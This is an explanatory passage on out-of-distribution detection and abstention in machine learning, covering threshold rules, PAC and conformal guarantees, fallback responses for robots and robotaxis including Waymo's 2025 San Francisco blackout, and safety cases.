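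Engineers can make the data less dependent on the policy by having the robot repeat a fixed movement, such as a short braking test, at set intervals. They can then compare the results from day to day, whatever route the robot has taken. But the robot can still reach a wet floor between tests, and it can test only the floor it is on.

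## Setting the threshold and what can be guaranteed

Turning a score into a decision requires choosing a threshold. The best threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with declining to answer, and on how often out-of-scope inputs arrive.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs $d$. If the most likely label has probability $p_{\max}$, answering costs $1 - p_{\max}$ on average. The system should therefore abstain when $1 - p_{\max} > d$, or

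$$p_{\max} < 1 - d.$$

This is *Chow's rule*, after C. K. Chow, who studied the problem in the 1950s for machines that read characters. If a misread postcode costs £2 and having a clerk read it costs 20p, then $d = 0.1$, and the machine should answer only when its top label has a probability of at least 90%. With two possible labels, the top one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the machine should never abstain if $d$ is above 0.5.

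No rule has a lower average cost than Chow's if the probabilities are correct, but they are usually wrong for foreign inputs. The two-label classifier described earlier gave an aeroplane a 95% probability of being a cat. Under Chow's rule with $d = 0.1$, it answers at an expected cost of 0.05, but the actual cost is 1. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) point out that such cases are easy to construct for classifiers that can abstain.

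The rule would be easy to correct if we knew $\pi(x)$, the probability that input $x$ is foreign. The top label is right with probability $(1 - \pi(x))\,p_{\max}$, so the system should abstain when this falls below $1 - d$. It would abstain on the aeroplane if $\pi(x)$ were above about 5%. But the training data alone don't determine $\pi(x)$.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and 1% of 10,000 inputs are foreign. It flags 95 of the 100 foreign inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so only 95 of the 590 flagged inputs, or about 16%, are foreign. This share changes greatly with the base rate, even if the detector and its AUROC stay the same.

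| Foreign share of inputs | Flagged, out of 10,000 | Share of flagged inputs that are foreign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 509 | 2% |
| 1% | 590 | 16% |
| 10% | 1,400 | 68% |

Whether a 16% share is acceptable depends on $d$. Suppose the system answers every ordinary input correctly and every foreign one wrongly. Without the detector, the total loss over the 10,000 inputs is 100. With it, the loss is 5 for the missed foreign inputs plus $590d$ for the abstentions, so the detector helps only if $d$ is below 0.16. This is Chow's rule applied to the flagged inputs as a group. If $d$ is 0.3, the total rises to 182, and the operator would do better without the detector.

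A stricter threshold might lower the false-alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 80%. The detector would then flag 179 inputs, of which 45% would be foreign, but it would miss 20 foreign inputs instead of 5.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe a system that can abstain. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those answers. If $c(x)$ is its confidence and $t$ the threshold,

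$$\text{coverage}(t) = P(c(X) \ge t), \qquad \text{risk}(t) = P(\text{error} \mid c(X) \ge t).$$

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) measured both for a model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways. It reports accuracy, which is 1 minus the risk.

| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 7% |
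| 0.95 | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The last row looks safe enough to automate, but it covers only about 90 of the 10,000 stays.

Engineers can bound the selective risk with held-out data. If a system makes 10 errors on 1,000 held-out inputs that it accepts at a fixed threshold, they can be 95% confident that its risk is below 1.7%. If they try many thresholds and keep the best, they need to correct for multiple tests. The bound holds only if future inputs come from the same source. If the true risk is 1%, and foreign inputs come to make up 1% of what the system accepts, and it answers all of them wrongly, the risk rises to about 2%.

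### A guaranteed detection rate

Liu and colleagues found a way to guarantee the detection rate. Their method needs a clean sample of familiar inputs and an unlabelled sample in which a known share $\alpha$ is foreign. For example, a biologist may have images of known species of stream insects and a new river sample, and know from experience that about 10% of the specimens in the new sample belong to other species.

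They run an anomaly detector on both samples, with higher scores for more foreign inputs. Let $F_0(u)$, $F_a(u)$ and $F_m(u)$ be the shares of familiar, foreign and mixed inputs that score at most $u$. Since the mixed sample combines the other two,

$$F_m(u) = (1-\alpha)F_0(u) + \alpha F_a(u), \quad\text{so}\quad F_a(u) = \frac{F_m(u) - (1-\alpha)F_0(u)}{\alpha}.$$

This gives the distribution of foreign scores without labelled foreign inputs. To target a 95% detection rate, the algorithm picks the highest threshold at which the estimated $F_a$ is no more than 0.05. Suppose 98% of the clean sample and 88.7% of the mixed sample score below a threshold, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Then $F_a = (0.887 - 0.9 \times 0.98)/0.1 = 0.05$, so this threshold should catch 95% of foreign inputs with a false-alarm rate of 2%.

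Dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies sampling errors. If the mixed figure were 89.2% instead of 88.7%, the estimate of $F_a$ would double to 0.10. The theorem allows for this. If each sample has $n$ inputs and

$$n > \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2,$$

then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the threshold catches at least a share $1 - q - \varepsilon$ of foreign inputs, where $q$ is the miss rate the algorithm aims for. This is a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee, meaning that the result is close to the target with high probability. With $q = \varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, guaranteeing 90% detection takes about 315,000 inputs per sample if 10% of the mixture is foreign, and about 35 million if 1% is.

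The experiments needed far fewer. Liu and colleagues aimed for 95% detection on synthetic data and averaged over 100 runs.

| Foreign share of the mixed sample | Inputs per sample | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 71% | 3% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 92% | 5% |
| 10% | 100 | 91% | 10% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 95% | 3% |

In the first row, the mixed sample contained about one foreign input on average, so there was almost nothing to learn from.

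The detection guarantee holds however bad the anomaly detector is, but a bad detector must flag many familiar inputs to meet it. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the algorithm scored inputs by maximum softmax probability. When 10% of the photographs were foreign and the target was to detect 95% of those, it detected 90% of them and flagged 62% of the familiar photographs. On six simpler datasets, false-alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%.

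An upper bound on $\alpha$ is enough for the guarantee if foreign inputs tend to score higher than familiar ones. However, overestimating $\alpha$ causes more false alarms. In some tests, an overestimate of one percentage point or less raised the false-alarm rate by up to 34 points.

The guarantee also assumes that future foreign inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample, though their share may change. This is reasonable for a river survey, but not for inputs from an attacker, as Liu and colleagues say, or for a kind of input that first appears after release.

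### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* needs no foreign examples, but it controls the false-alarm rate instead. Suppose an engineer scores 99 ordinary pictures that the model did not train on. If a new picture is also ordinary, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, ignoring ties. So if the system flags a new picture when its score is among the five most foreign, an ordinary picture has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, whatever the score measures.

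This requires the 100 pictures to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Successive frames from a robot's camera are not exchangeable, and neither are summer and autumn photographs in the plant app. Doku notes that versions for drifting data restore some guarantees by changing the calibration procedure.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average. If a tenth of a robot's pictures come from night shifts, the rate could be 1% by day and 41% at night. The guarantee does not cover foreign inputs, because they are not exchangeable with the ordinary ones. If the score had the same distribution for foreign and ordinary inputs, the detector would flag 5% of each.

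More commonly, the method returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with, say, 95% probability. It includes every label that fits the input about as well as the correct labels fitted the calibration examples. Given a fox, a classifier of cats and dogs might return an empty set, which is a useful warning, but it might also return a set containing only "dog", which looks the same as a precise and reliable answer.

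### Knowing what it knows

A stricter standard is *knows-what-it-knows* (KWIK) learning. Inputs arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. For each input, the learner must either give an answer or output "I don't know", and it observes the outcome after an "I don't know". With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every answer must be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. The number of "I don't know" outputs must also stay below a fixed limit, however many inputs arrive.

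Suppose the delivery robot is learning which floors are slippery, and it considers four rules: wet floors, polished floors, floors that are wet or polished, and floors that are both. It answers only when all the rules it has not yet eliminated give the same answer.

| Floor | Rules that predict "slippery" | Robot's answer | Outcome | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, unpolished | None | "Not slippery" | – | All four |
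| Wet, unpolished | Wet; either | "I don't know" | Slippery | Wet; either |
| Dry, polished | Either | "I don't know" | Slippery | Either |

Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so the robot can say it at most three times. A robot that went with the majority would ask less often but would sometimes be wrong.

AI safety researchers use the term *inductive ambiguity identification* for the wider problem of getting a learner to detect when its training data leave the right answer open, and to request clarification. KWIK learning makes this precise by treating a case as ambiguous when the rules that fit the data give different answers for it. In CoinRun, "go right" and "get the coin" both fit the training levels, so a learner that tracked both goals would request clarification when the coin was moved.

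The true rule has to be on the learner's list. If floury floors are also slippery, the robot will confidently call a dry, unpolished, floury floor safe, because no rule on its list mentions flour.

Letting an adversary choose the order is also very demanding. Suppose the robot is learning the heaviest parcel its lift can raise. An adversary can always pick a weight between the heaviest known success and the lightest known failure, so the robot never stops saying "I don't know". In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) note that even simple classes such as intervals on a line are impossible to learn in this setting. They also cite work that allows the learner some mistakes so that it says "I don't know" less often.

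### Arbitrary inputs, seen in advance

Goldwasser and colleagues make the problem easier by giving the learner a batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides which ones to answer. The training inputs come from a distribution $P$ and the test inputs from any distribution $Q$ at all. The learner returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to classify. If $f$ gives the right answers, the goal is

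$$P(x \notin S) + Q(h(x) \ne f(x) \text{ and } x \in S) \le \varepsilon.$$

The first term is the rejection rate on ordinary inputs, and the second is the rate of wrong answers on test inputs. Rejections under $Q$ can have no fixed limit, because a learner that receives only unfamiliar inputs may have to reject them all.

The batch is necessary because an adversary who finds one error can repeat it indefinitely, and the copies may look suspicious only when seen together. The algorithm, Rejectron, trains $h$ in the usual way. Then, like the disagreement-based monitors for deployed models, it searches for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on all the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects the inputs where the two disagree and repeats the search until no remaining disagreement is larger than a chosen tolerance.

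For example, suppose the robot's lift raised every training parcel under 20 kg and failed on every one over 80 kg, and $h$ puts the cutoff at 50 kg. If 30% of the new parcels weigh between 20 and 50 kg, a classifier with its cutoff at 20 kg fits the training data just as well but disagrees with $h$ about all of them, so Rejectron rejects that range. If 1% weigh between 50 and 80 kg and the tolerance is 5%, Rejectron accepts them, since $h$ can be wrong there about at most 1% of the batch.

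The proof relies on the fact that the true rule $f$ is one of the classifiers Rejectron searches and fits the training data perfectly. If $h$ were wrong about more of the accepted test inputs than the tolerance allows, $f$ would differ from $h$ on those inputs, and the search would continue. Rejectron also never rejects a training input, so it should rarely reject new inputs from the same source.

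With $n$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the error rate is at most $2\varepsilon^*$ and the rejection rate on ordinary inputs is at most $\varepsilon^*$, with probability $1 - \delta$, where

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8D\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $D$ is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. For a single cutoff, $D = 1$. With $\delta = 0.05$, 10,000 parcels of each kind guarantee an error rate below 19% and a rejection rate below 10%. A million of each lower these to about 2% and 1%. The bound is of little use for a large neural network, because if $D$ were a million, $\varepsilon^*$ would stay above 1 until $n$ passed 150 million.

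The error rate in this theorem is the share of all test inputs that are answered wrongly, so it is not the selective risk. If Rejectron answers 10% of the test inputs and is wrong on 2% of all test inputs, a fifth of its answers are wrong.

The theorem also requires $f$ to be among the available classifiers and to stay the same between training and use. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a filter for illegal images, whose correct answers change if the law changes. The plant app's berry photograph also fails the requirement, because no single response to it is right for every user. The team also shows that if even the best available classifier is wrong about a share $\eta$ of inputs, no method can guarantee errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is around 10% for $\eta = 1\%$.

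One relative of Rejectron needs no training labels. In a small test, researchers trained it on handwritten lower-case letters and then gave it a mix of lower and upper case. It classified accurately, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals. The researchers warn against using such methods where rejection itself does harm. If a face classifier trained mainly on light-skinned people rejects most dark-skinned people, the remedy is to collect better data or not use the system.

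### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, if familiar and foreign inputs may overlap, a detector trained only on familiar data cannot come close to the best possible performance for every foreign distribution it might face, however much of that data it has.

For example, suppose familiar inputs are A or B with equal probability, and half of all inputs in use are foreign. Every foreign input looks like A in one world and like B in another.

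| Detector's rule | Error rate if foreign inputs look like A | Error rate if foreign inputs look like B |
|---|---|---|
| Reject A only | 25% | 75% |
| Reject B only | 75% | 25% |
| Accept both | 50% | 50% |
| Reject both | 50% | 50% |

The best achievable error rate is 25% in both worlds, but achieving it requires a different rule in each. The training data are the same in both, so no amount of data is enough to determine which rule to use.

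Fang and colleagues also found impossibility results for cases where familiar and foreign inputs never overlap. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that for one family of these problems, detection is learnable only if every possible detector is available, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. A smaller set may not include the right detector. For example, if familiar inputs cluster around 1 and 9, foreign ones fall around 5, and each available detector accepts a single range of numbers, then every detector must accept the foreign inputs or reject one of the familiar clusters.

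These theorems are consistent with the guarantees above, because Liu et al. and Goldwasser et al. both let the learner see unlabelled data from the conditions it will face, while the detectors in the theorems see none. The theorems also leave open whether detectors work on typical inputs, since a detector meets their standard only if it succeeds on every foreign distribution in a family.

Later theoretical results are more positive. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size must suffice for every distribution in the family, from non-uniform learnability, where the sample size may depend on the distribution. They show that in several cases OOD detection is learnable under the weaker, non-uniform standard but not under the uniform one, and they provide algorithms for the learnable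 cases.

The difference shows up in a detector that memorises every kind of familiar input it has seen and rejects everything else. With 10 equally common kinds, it needs 44 examples to bring its expected false-alarm rate down to 1%, and with a million it needs about 4.6 million. Some finite number of examples is always enough, but an engineer who doesn't know how many kinds exist can't work out that number in advance.

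### Good detection and useful abstention

Even a very good detector may not improve the system's decisions. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, tested this on fetal ultrasound scans. The main classifier identified whether a scan showed the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. Three others identified the scanner model, the type of image or the mother's weight group. The researchers trained each of the four classifiers with every combination of eight uncertainty estimation methods and five random seeds, for 160 models in total.

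The scanner classifiers were the best at detecting scans from other hospitals with almost every method, including a set from less advanced machines in Africa. The researchers then used each model's uncertainty to decide when the main classifier should abstain, and measured its accuracy across all levels of coverage. The scanner classifiers' uncertainty generally worked worse for this than the main classifier's own.

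The likely reason is that a scan from an unfamiliar machine, like the daisy in the snow, can still be easy to classify. Suppose a model makes 45 errors on 900 scans from a clinic's own machine and 10 errors on 100 scans from a new one. A perfect detector of new machines would reject all 100 new scans, but this would lower the error rate only from 5.5% to 5%. If a score instead rejected 100 scans that included 40 of the 55 errors, the error rate would fall to 1.7%. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a method by its detection performance when deciding whether a model needs retraining, and by its abstention performance when referring difficult cases to a doctor.

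The best detector also depended on the type of shift. The main classifier was by far the best at detecting scans of other body parts from the original hospital, because it had learned to distinguish anatomy.

Doku studied when abstention helps systems that rank options, such as film recommenders. He proved that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the remaining cases if and only if no confidence band has higher accuracy than all the cases above it combined. Suppose a system is right 60% of the time at low confidence, 90% at medium and 80% at high, with equal numbers of cases in each band. Rejecting the low band raises its accuracy from 77% to 85%, but rejecting the medium band as well lowers it to 80%.

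He tested this on 100,000 film ratings, with confidence based on how many ratings the system had for each user and film. When the test users were new, the typical error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 stars as the system abstained on more cases, up to 25%. When the test ratings came from a later period, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 stars at 10% abstention, then rose to 1.035 at 25%, which was worse than never abstaining. Because confidence depends on the number of ratings, it can be high for a user with hundreds of old ratings even if their taste has changed.

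Recalculating the thresholds on recent data didn't help, because the scores still ranked the cases wrongly. Using disagreement among five models instead reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001 stars. Doku also trained a classifier to recognise the exceptional cases in which the recommender made large errors. Its AUROC fell from about 0.71 on the training data to between 0.61 and 0.62 on the test data, so the exceptional cases from before the shift were of limited use for recognising those after it.

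These experiments tested confidence scores and error predictors, not novelty detectors. The evidence that abstention can backfire comes mainly from this one set of ratings, where the differences were small. Doku recommends checking for inverted confidence bands on held-out data before release, but if those data predate the change, the check can pass and the problem can still appear later.

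## What the system does after a warning

When a classifier abstains, someone can usually fill in the missing answer later. A moving robot or car has no neutral way to abstain, because its surroundings keep changing while it waits. Chow's rule assigns the same penalty $d$ to every abstention, but a delivery robot that stops in an empty corridor does much less harm than one that stops in front of a fire exit.

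An agent that acts over time has six main responses.

| Response | What it needs | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue cautiously** | A lower speed or wider margins that make mistakes less harmful | Moving slowly creates a new danger, or the harm doesn't depend on speed |
| **Gather information** | Time, and a test or sensor that can distinguish the possibilities | The test can itself cause the harm |
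| **Ask a person** | A working connection, somebody free to answer, and a safe way to wait | The answer comes too late |
| **Switch to a simpler controller** | A controller whose assumptions still hold, and time to hand over | The same change defeats both controllers |
| **Stop** | A place where a stationary machine is not a hazard | Other people can't avoid it, or a half-finished task is dangerous |
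| **Refuse at the start** | A check of the conditions before the task begins | Somebody depends on the task and has no alternative |

No response to a warning is safe in every situation. Suppose a car's detector raises an alarm on a motorway. Continuing at full speed causes a crash 10% of the time if the alarm is real and is harmless if it is false. Stopping in the lane causes a crash 1% of the time either way. Pulling onto the hard shoulder causes a crash 2.1% of the time if the alarm is real and 0.1% of the time if it is false.

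| Response | Crash risk if 5% of alarms are real | Crash risk if 20% of alarms are real |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | 0.5% | 2% |
| Stop in the lane | 1% | 1% |
| Pull onto the hard shoulder | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Pulling onto the shoulder is the best choice whether 5% or 20% of alarms are real. On a bridge without a shoulder, the car should keep going at 5% and stop at 20%. The right response therefore depends on the share of alarms that are false as well as on the road.

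### Fallbacks have assumptions too

A common design pairs a learned controller with a simpler one that engineers can analyse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes a version in which a program repeatedly calculates which states the machine could soon reach. If any of them is unsafe, the program hands control to the simpler controller.

The calculation needs a model of how the machine moves. A delivery robot travelling at 2 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² stops within 1 metre. If a wet floor reduces its braking to 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 metres. A program that uses the dry-floor braking rate will switch to the safety controller 1 metre from the wall, and the robot will hit the wall. The safety controller is simple and correct, but it relies on the same false assumption as the learned controller, that the floor is dry.

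Some newer systems generate a fallback in real time. FORTRESS, one of the systems reviewed, uses foundation models to suggest fallback goals for a robot, then plans a path that avoids states resembling known failures. This offers more options than a fixed rule such as "return to base", but the fallback can still lead to a kind of failure that nobody has recorded.

### What the driving standards ask for

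Developers of automated vehicles start from the operational design domain, the conditions the vehicle is built for. The simplest safeguard is to refuse trips that would leave this domain. If conditions move outside it during a trip, the vehicle has to reach a *minimal risk condition*, usually by stopping where the risk of a crash is low. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation.

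How low the risk must be is disputed. Smith, a legal scholar, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition needs a minimum standard. He thinks a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, where the system may rely on a person to take over, rather than level 4, where it must handle the fallback itself. He would accept level 4 if the car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits.

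ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", deals with vehicles that work as designed but cannot cope with a situation. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers can reduce known hazards by redesigning the system or narrowing its domain. They must first find the unknown ones through analysis, simulation, road tests and monitoring after release. They can't show that none remain, so they argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small.

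Test mileage partly supports that argument. If a fleet drives 100 million miles without meeting a particular hazard, its developers can be 95% confident that the hazard occurs less than once in 33 million miles. It could still occur three times in the next 100 million miles. The calculation also assumes that each mile is independent, which is false when one event affects every car in a city.

### When a whole fleet asks for help

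On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's robotaxis responded. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the outage caused a spike in requests, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

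Waymo had adopted these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and it reports that they worked in smaller outages. It knew that a car might meet a dark traffic signal, but it had not prepared adequately for hundreds of cars meeting them on the same evening.

Waymo said at a March 2026 hearing that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KQED also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis were stuck for at least two minutes during the blackout. That number may count stoppages rather than cars, since *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, by Jacobs, puts the Bay Area fleet at just over 800.

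A rough model with invented figures shows how such a queue forms. Suppose 20 operators serve 800 cars and each request takes one minute, so the operators can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request once every two hours, which adds up to about seven a minute, and the operators easily keep up.

In a blackout, each car needs help after every five minutes of driving. The operators can still answer only 20 requests a minute, so each car gets one answer every 40 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes, spends one being helped and waits for the other 34. At any moment, about 680 of the 800 cars are waiting. Doubling the number of operators would cut the wait to 14 minutes, but eliminating it would take about 133 operators.

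The real delays also affected emergency services. A dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, KQED reports. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. The company paused its service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and first responders had moved cars twice.

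Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue may have added to the delays caused by the shortage of operators. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have needed to free particular cars first. He also notes that a loss of wireless service would have cut the cars off from remote help. Smith is speculating, and the main evidence about the cause comes from Waymo itself.

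Waymo has since improved its staffing for major incidents and begun sending its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions without an operator's help. For blackouts, this is better than hiring operators to answer the same question hundreds of times, because it gives the policy the context it lacked. But it works only for causes that the company can recognise and describe to the fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Koopman wants regulators to require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, and that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants backup remote operations.

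In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). That same week, the state in effect narrowed the cars' operating domain by ordering Waymo to stop driving on California freeways, after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*).

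### Learning to be cautious

Waymo's engineers chose the confirmation checks, whereas Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, investigated whether an agent could discover a cautious action for itself. They trained it on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with eleven available actions. Ten actions each named a digit and earned 1 point if correct and nothing otherwise. The eleventh, which the researchers thought of as asking for help, always earned 0.25 points, but the agent received only the action's number and its rewards. They then tested the agent on pictures of clothes and letters.

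Their method trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict rewards. The agent repeatedly samples $N$ of the networks, selects the $k$ that predict the lowest rewards for its policy, and improves the policy against those $k$. This is a softer form of the worst-case planning used in Lavaland.

Suppose four networks predict that calling a boot "5" would earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0 points. The average is 0.4, which is more than the guaranteed 0.25, so an ordinary agent would answer "5". A cautious agent that averages only the two lowest predictions would get 0.05, so it would take the 0.25.

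The most cautious policy used the single worst network of 20. When it planned for one new picture at a time, it asked for help on 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters. The ordinary agent asked 46 times less often on clothes and 69 times less often on letters. The letters the cautious policy didn't ask about mostly looked like digits, such as "o" and "s". On familiar digits, it asked less than 2% of the time, and every policy tested classified at least 96.9% of them correctly.

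The result depended heavily on how the agent planned. When it planned for all the clothes together, it asked for help on only 29% of them. The worst network was then the one whose predictions were lowest on average across the pictures, and its prediction for a particular boot could still be too high.

A second task had no help action. Naming a higher digit earned more if correct, from 1 point for "0" to 10 for "9", but lost more if wrong, from about 0.2 to 1.2 points. When shown clothes, the cautious policies chose lower digits, which limited their losses. A third task restored the help action and added an input showing whether help was available. When help wasn't available, the cautious policies never asked for it and chose low digits instead. A robotaxi would similarly need an input showing the length of the queue.

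Agents also needed enough experience to become cautious. In a version with noisy rewards, agents trained on 1% of the digits did not become more cautious when they planned for worse cases, apparently because they hadn't yet learned that the eleventh action was reliable.

The researchers also tested agents in a simple driving game. A car on a two-lane road earned 1 point for each square it advanced and lost points for leaving the road or hitting obstacles. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. When some appeared on the road, ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed. Cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds.

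Mohammedalamen and colleagues introduce their work with the example of a car that encounters snow for the first time. Their method would cover only part of that problem, because it assumes the agent knows how its actions affect the world and is uncertain only about the rewards. It could account for uncertainty about how bad a collision would be, but not about whether the brakes will work. The implementation also stores a separate entry for every state, so it would need substantial changes before it could control a real car.

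### Deciding when to ask

A robot can also ask for clarification when several plans remain plausible. Suppose somebody tells the delivery robot to leave a parcel "by the door" of an office that has two. A language model assigns scores of 0.55 to the front door, 0.40 to the back door and 0.05 to the window. The robot keeps every plan that scores at least 0.2, a threshold that engineers chose by using conformal prediction on earlier tasks so that the right plan is kept 95% of the time. Two plans remain here, so the robot asks which door to use. If only one remained, it would act without asking. KnowNo, a method from 2023, applied this idea to robots that plan with language models.

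If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses the right plan in at least 95% of tasks like those used for calibration. As with other uses of conformal prediction, this guarantee does not cover new kinds of task. For example, if the recipient is allergic to something in the parcel and nobody has told the robot, it may keep a single plan and deliver without asking.

A 95% success rate is also too low if one mistake can be fatal. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues therefore judge an agent by the product of its per-step probabilities instead of their average. The agent can ask a mentor what to do and apply the answer to similar situations.

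They prove that in general an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, however, the agent can do almost as well as the mentor while asking on a share of steps that falls towards zero. For example, a robot in a building with 50 kinds of floor might ask once about each kind, which is 50 questions in 100,000 moves. If the building kept producing new kinds of floor, the robot would have to keep asking. The robot also has to recognise that a floor is new. The mentor has to answer before the robot moves, and Waymo's cars could not count on prompt answers during the blackout.

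### Responding outside the design scope

Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, ask what a more general response would require. They distinguish three ways in which a situation can exceed an agent's design:

- The agent has the right features, but their values are outside its experience, as when a car trained at ordinary speeds has to travel far above 100 mph.
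- The sensors record something important, but the agent has no feature for it, as when a lane-following system encounters snow for the first time.
- The sensors cannot detect the difference at all, as when a car near a volcano can't distinguish lava from rocks.

The first of their eight requirements is that the agent survive, since it may not get a second attempt. It must also cope with irreversible events, long tasks with several goals, and incomplete observations. It should adapt its strategies, and do so as quickly as the situation demands. It should persist with its task on a first encounter and improve after only a few encounters.

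Wray and colleagues argue that no existing approach meets all eight criteria. A drone that returns to base has abandoned its mission, and it will do the same next time. An agent that heads for familiar states may be unable to get back to them. Replanning can take too long, and learning gradually from mistakes can be fatal. Combining replanning with a time limit and a fallback comes close, but a designer has to set the limit in advance, and the right limit depends on the situation. Ten seconds is too long for a car approaching a fallen tree, but a car parked beside the tree could take longer.

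One proposal is to borrow from psychological theories of *appraisal*, according to which people rapidly judge a situation by general qualities such as its novelty, its urgency and how much control they have. An agent could use similar ratings to choose how to decide. In a new situation, it might brake at once if the situation is urgent, and otherwise collect more information or ask.

This is a reasonable way to choose among the responses in the table, but Wray and colleagues have not implemented it, so their hypothesis that it could meet all eight requirements is untested. The approach also would not help the car near the volcano, which would rate lava and rocks as equally familiar and equally urgent.

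### Detectors as evidence in a safety case

Developers often have to present a *safety case* before releasing a safety-critical system. This is a structured argument, supported by documents and test results, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to the review of safety assurance, a detector can support this argument at two stages. During development, it can reveal parts of the intended domain that the training data cover poorly, and its accuracy can be one of the criteria for release. In operation, it can check whether the assumptions behind the argument still hold.

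The safety case must also specify what happens after each alarm. Suppose the delivery robot meets ten dangerous wet patches in every 1,000 hours of work. Its detector misses 5% of them, and when the detector does raise an alarm, the robot fails to stop in time in 10% of cases. If every failure causes an accident, the expected number is

$$10 \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10) = 1.45.$$

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would reduce the number of accidents to 1.09. Keeping the original detector and reducing failed stops to 2% would reduce it to 0.69. Reporting only the detection rate in a safety case would draw attention to the less useful improvement.

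*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* criticises researchers who treat "in distribution" as meaning "safe". A system that works correctly 99% of the time may still be dangerous, depending on what happens in the other 1%. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* recommends judging an error by its effect on the whole machine. For example, if a delivery drone's camera misses a pedestrian, the result could be disastrous unless another safeguard prevents a collision.

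If an alarm during operation reveals a kind of hazard that the tests did not include, the developers may have to retrain the model and also revise the safety case and the stated domain.

### Hiding discrimination behind uncertainty

A safety case usually assumes that the system abstains because it is uncertain. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) point out that an operator could fake this uncertainty. A lender that wanted to avoid certain applicants could label them "uncertain" and send them through a long review until many gave up, and regulators would see few outright rejections. Rabanser and colleagues also cite work on attacks in which outsiders trigger a system's fallback so often that the system becomes unavailable or needs costly human help.

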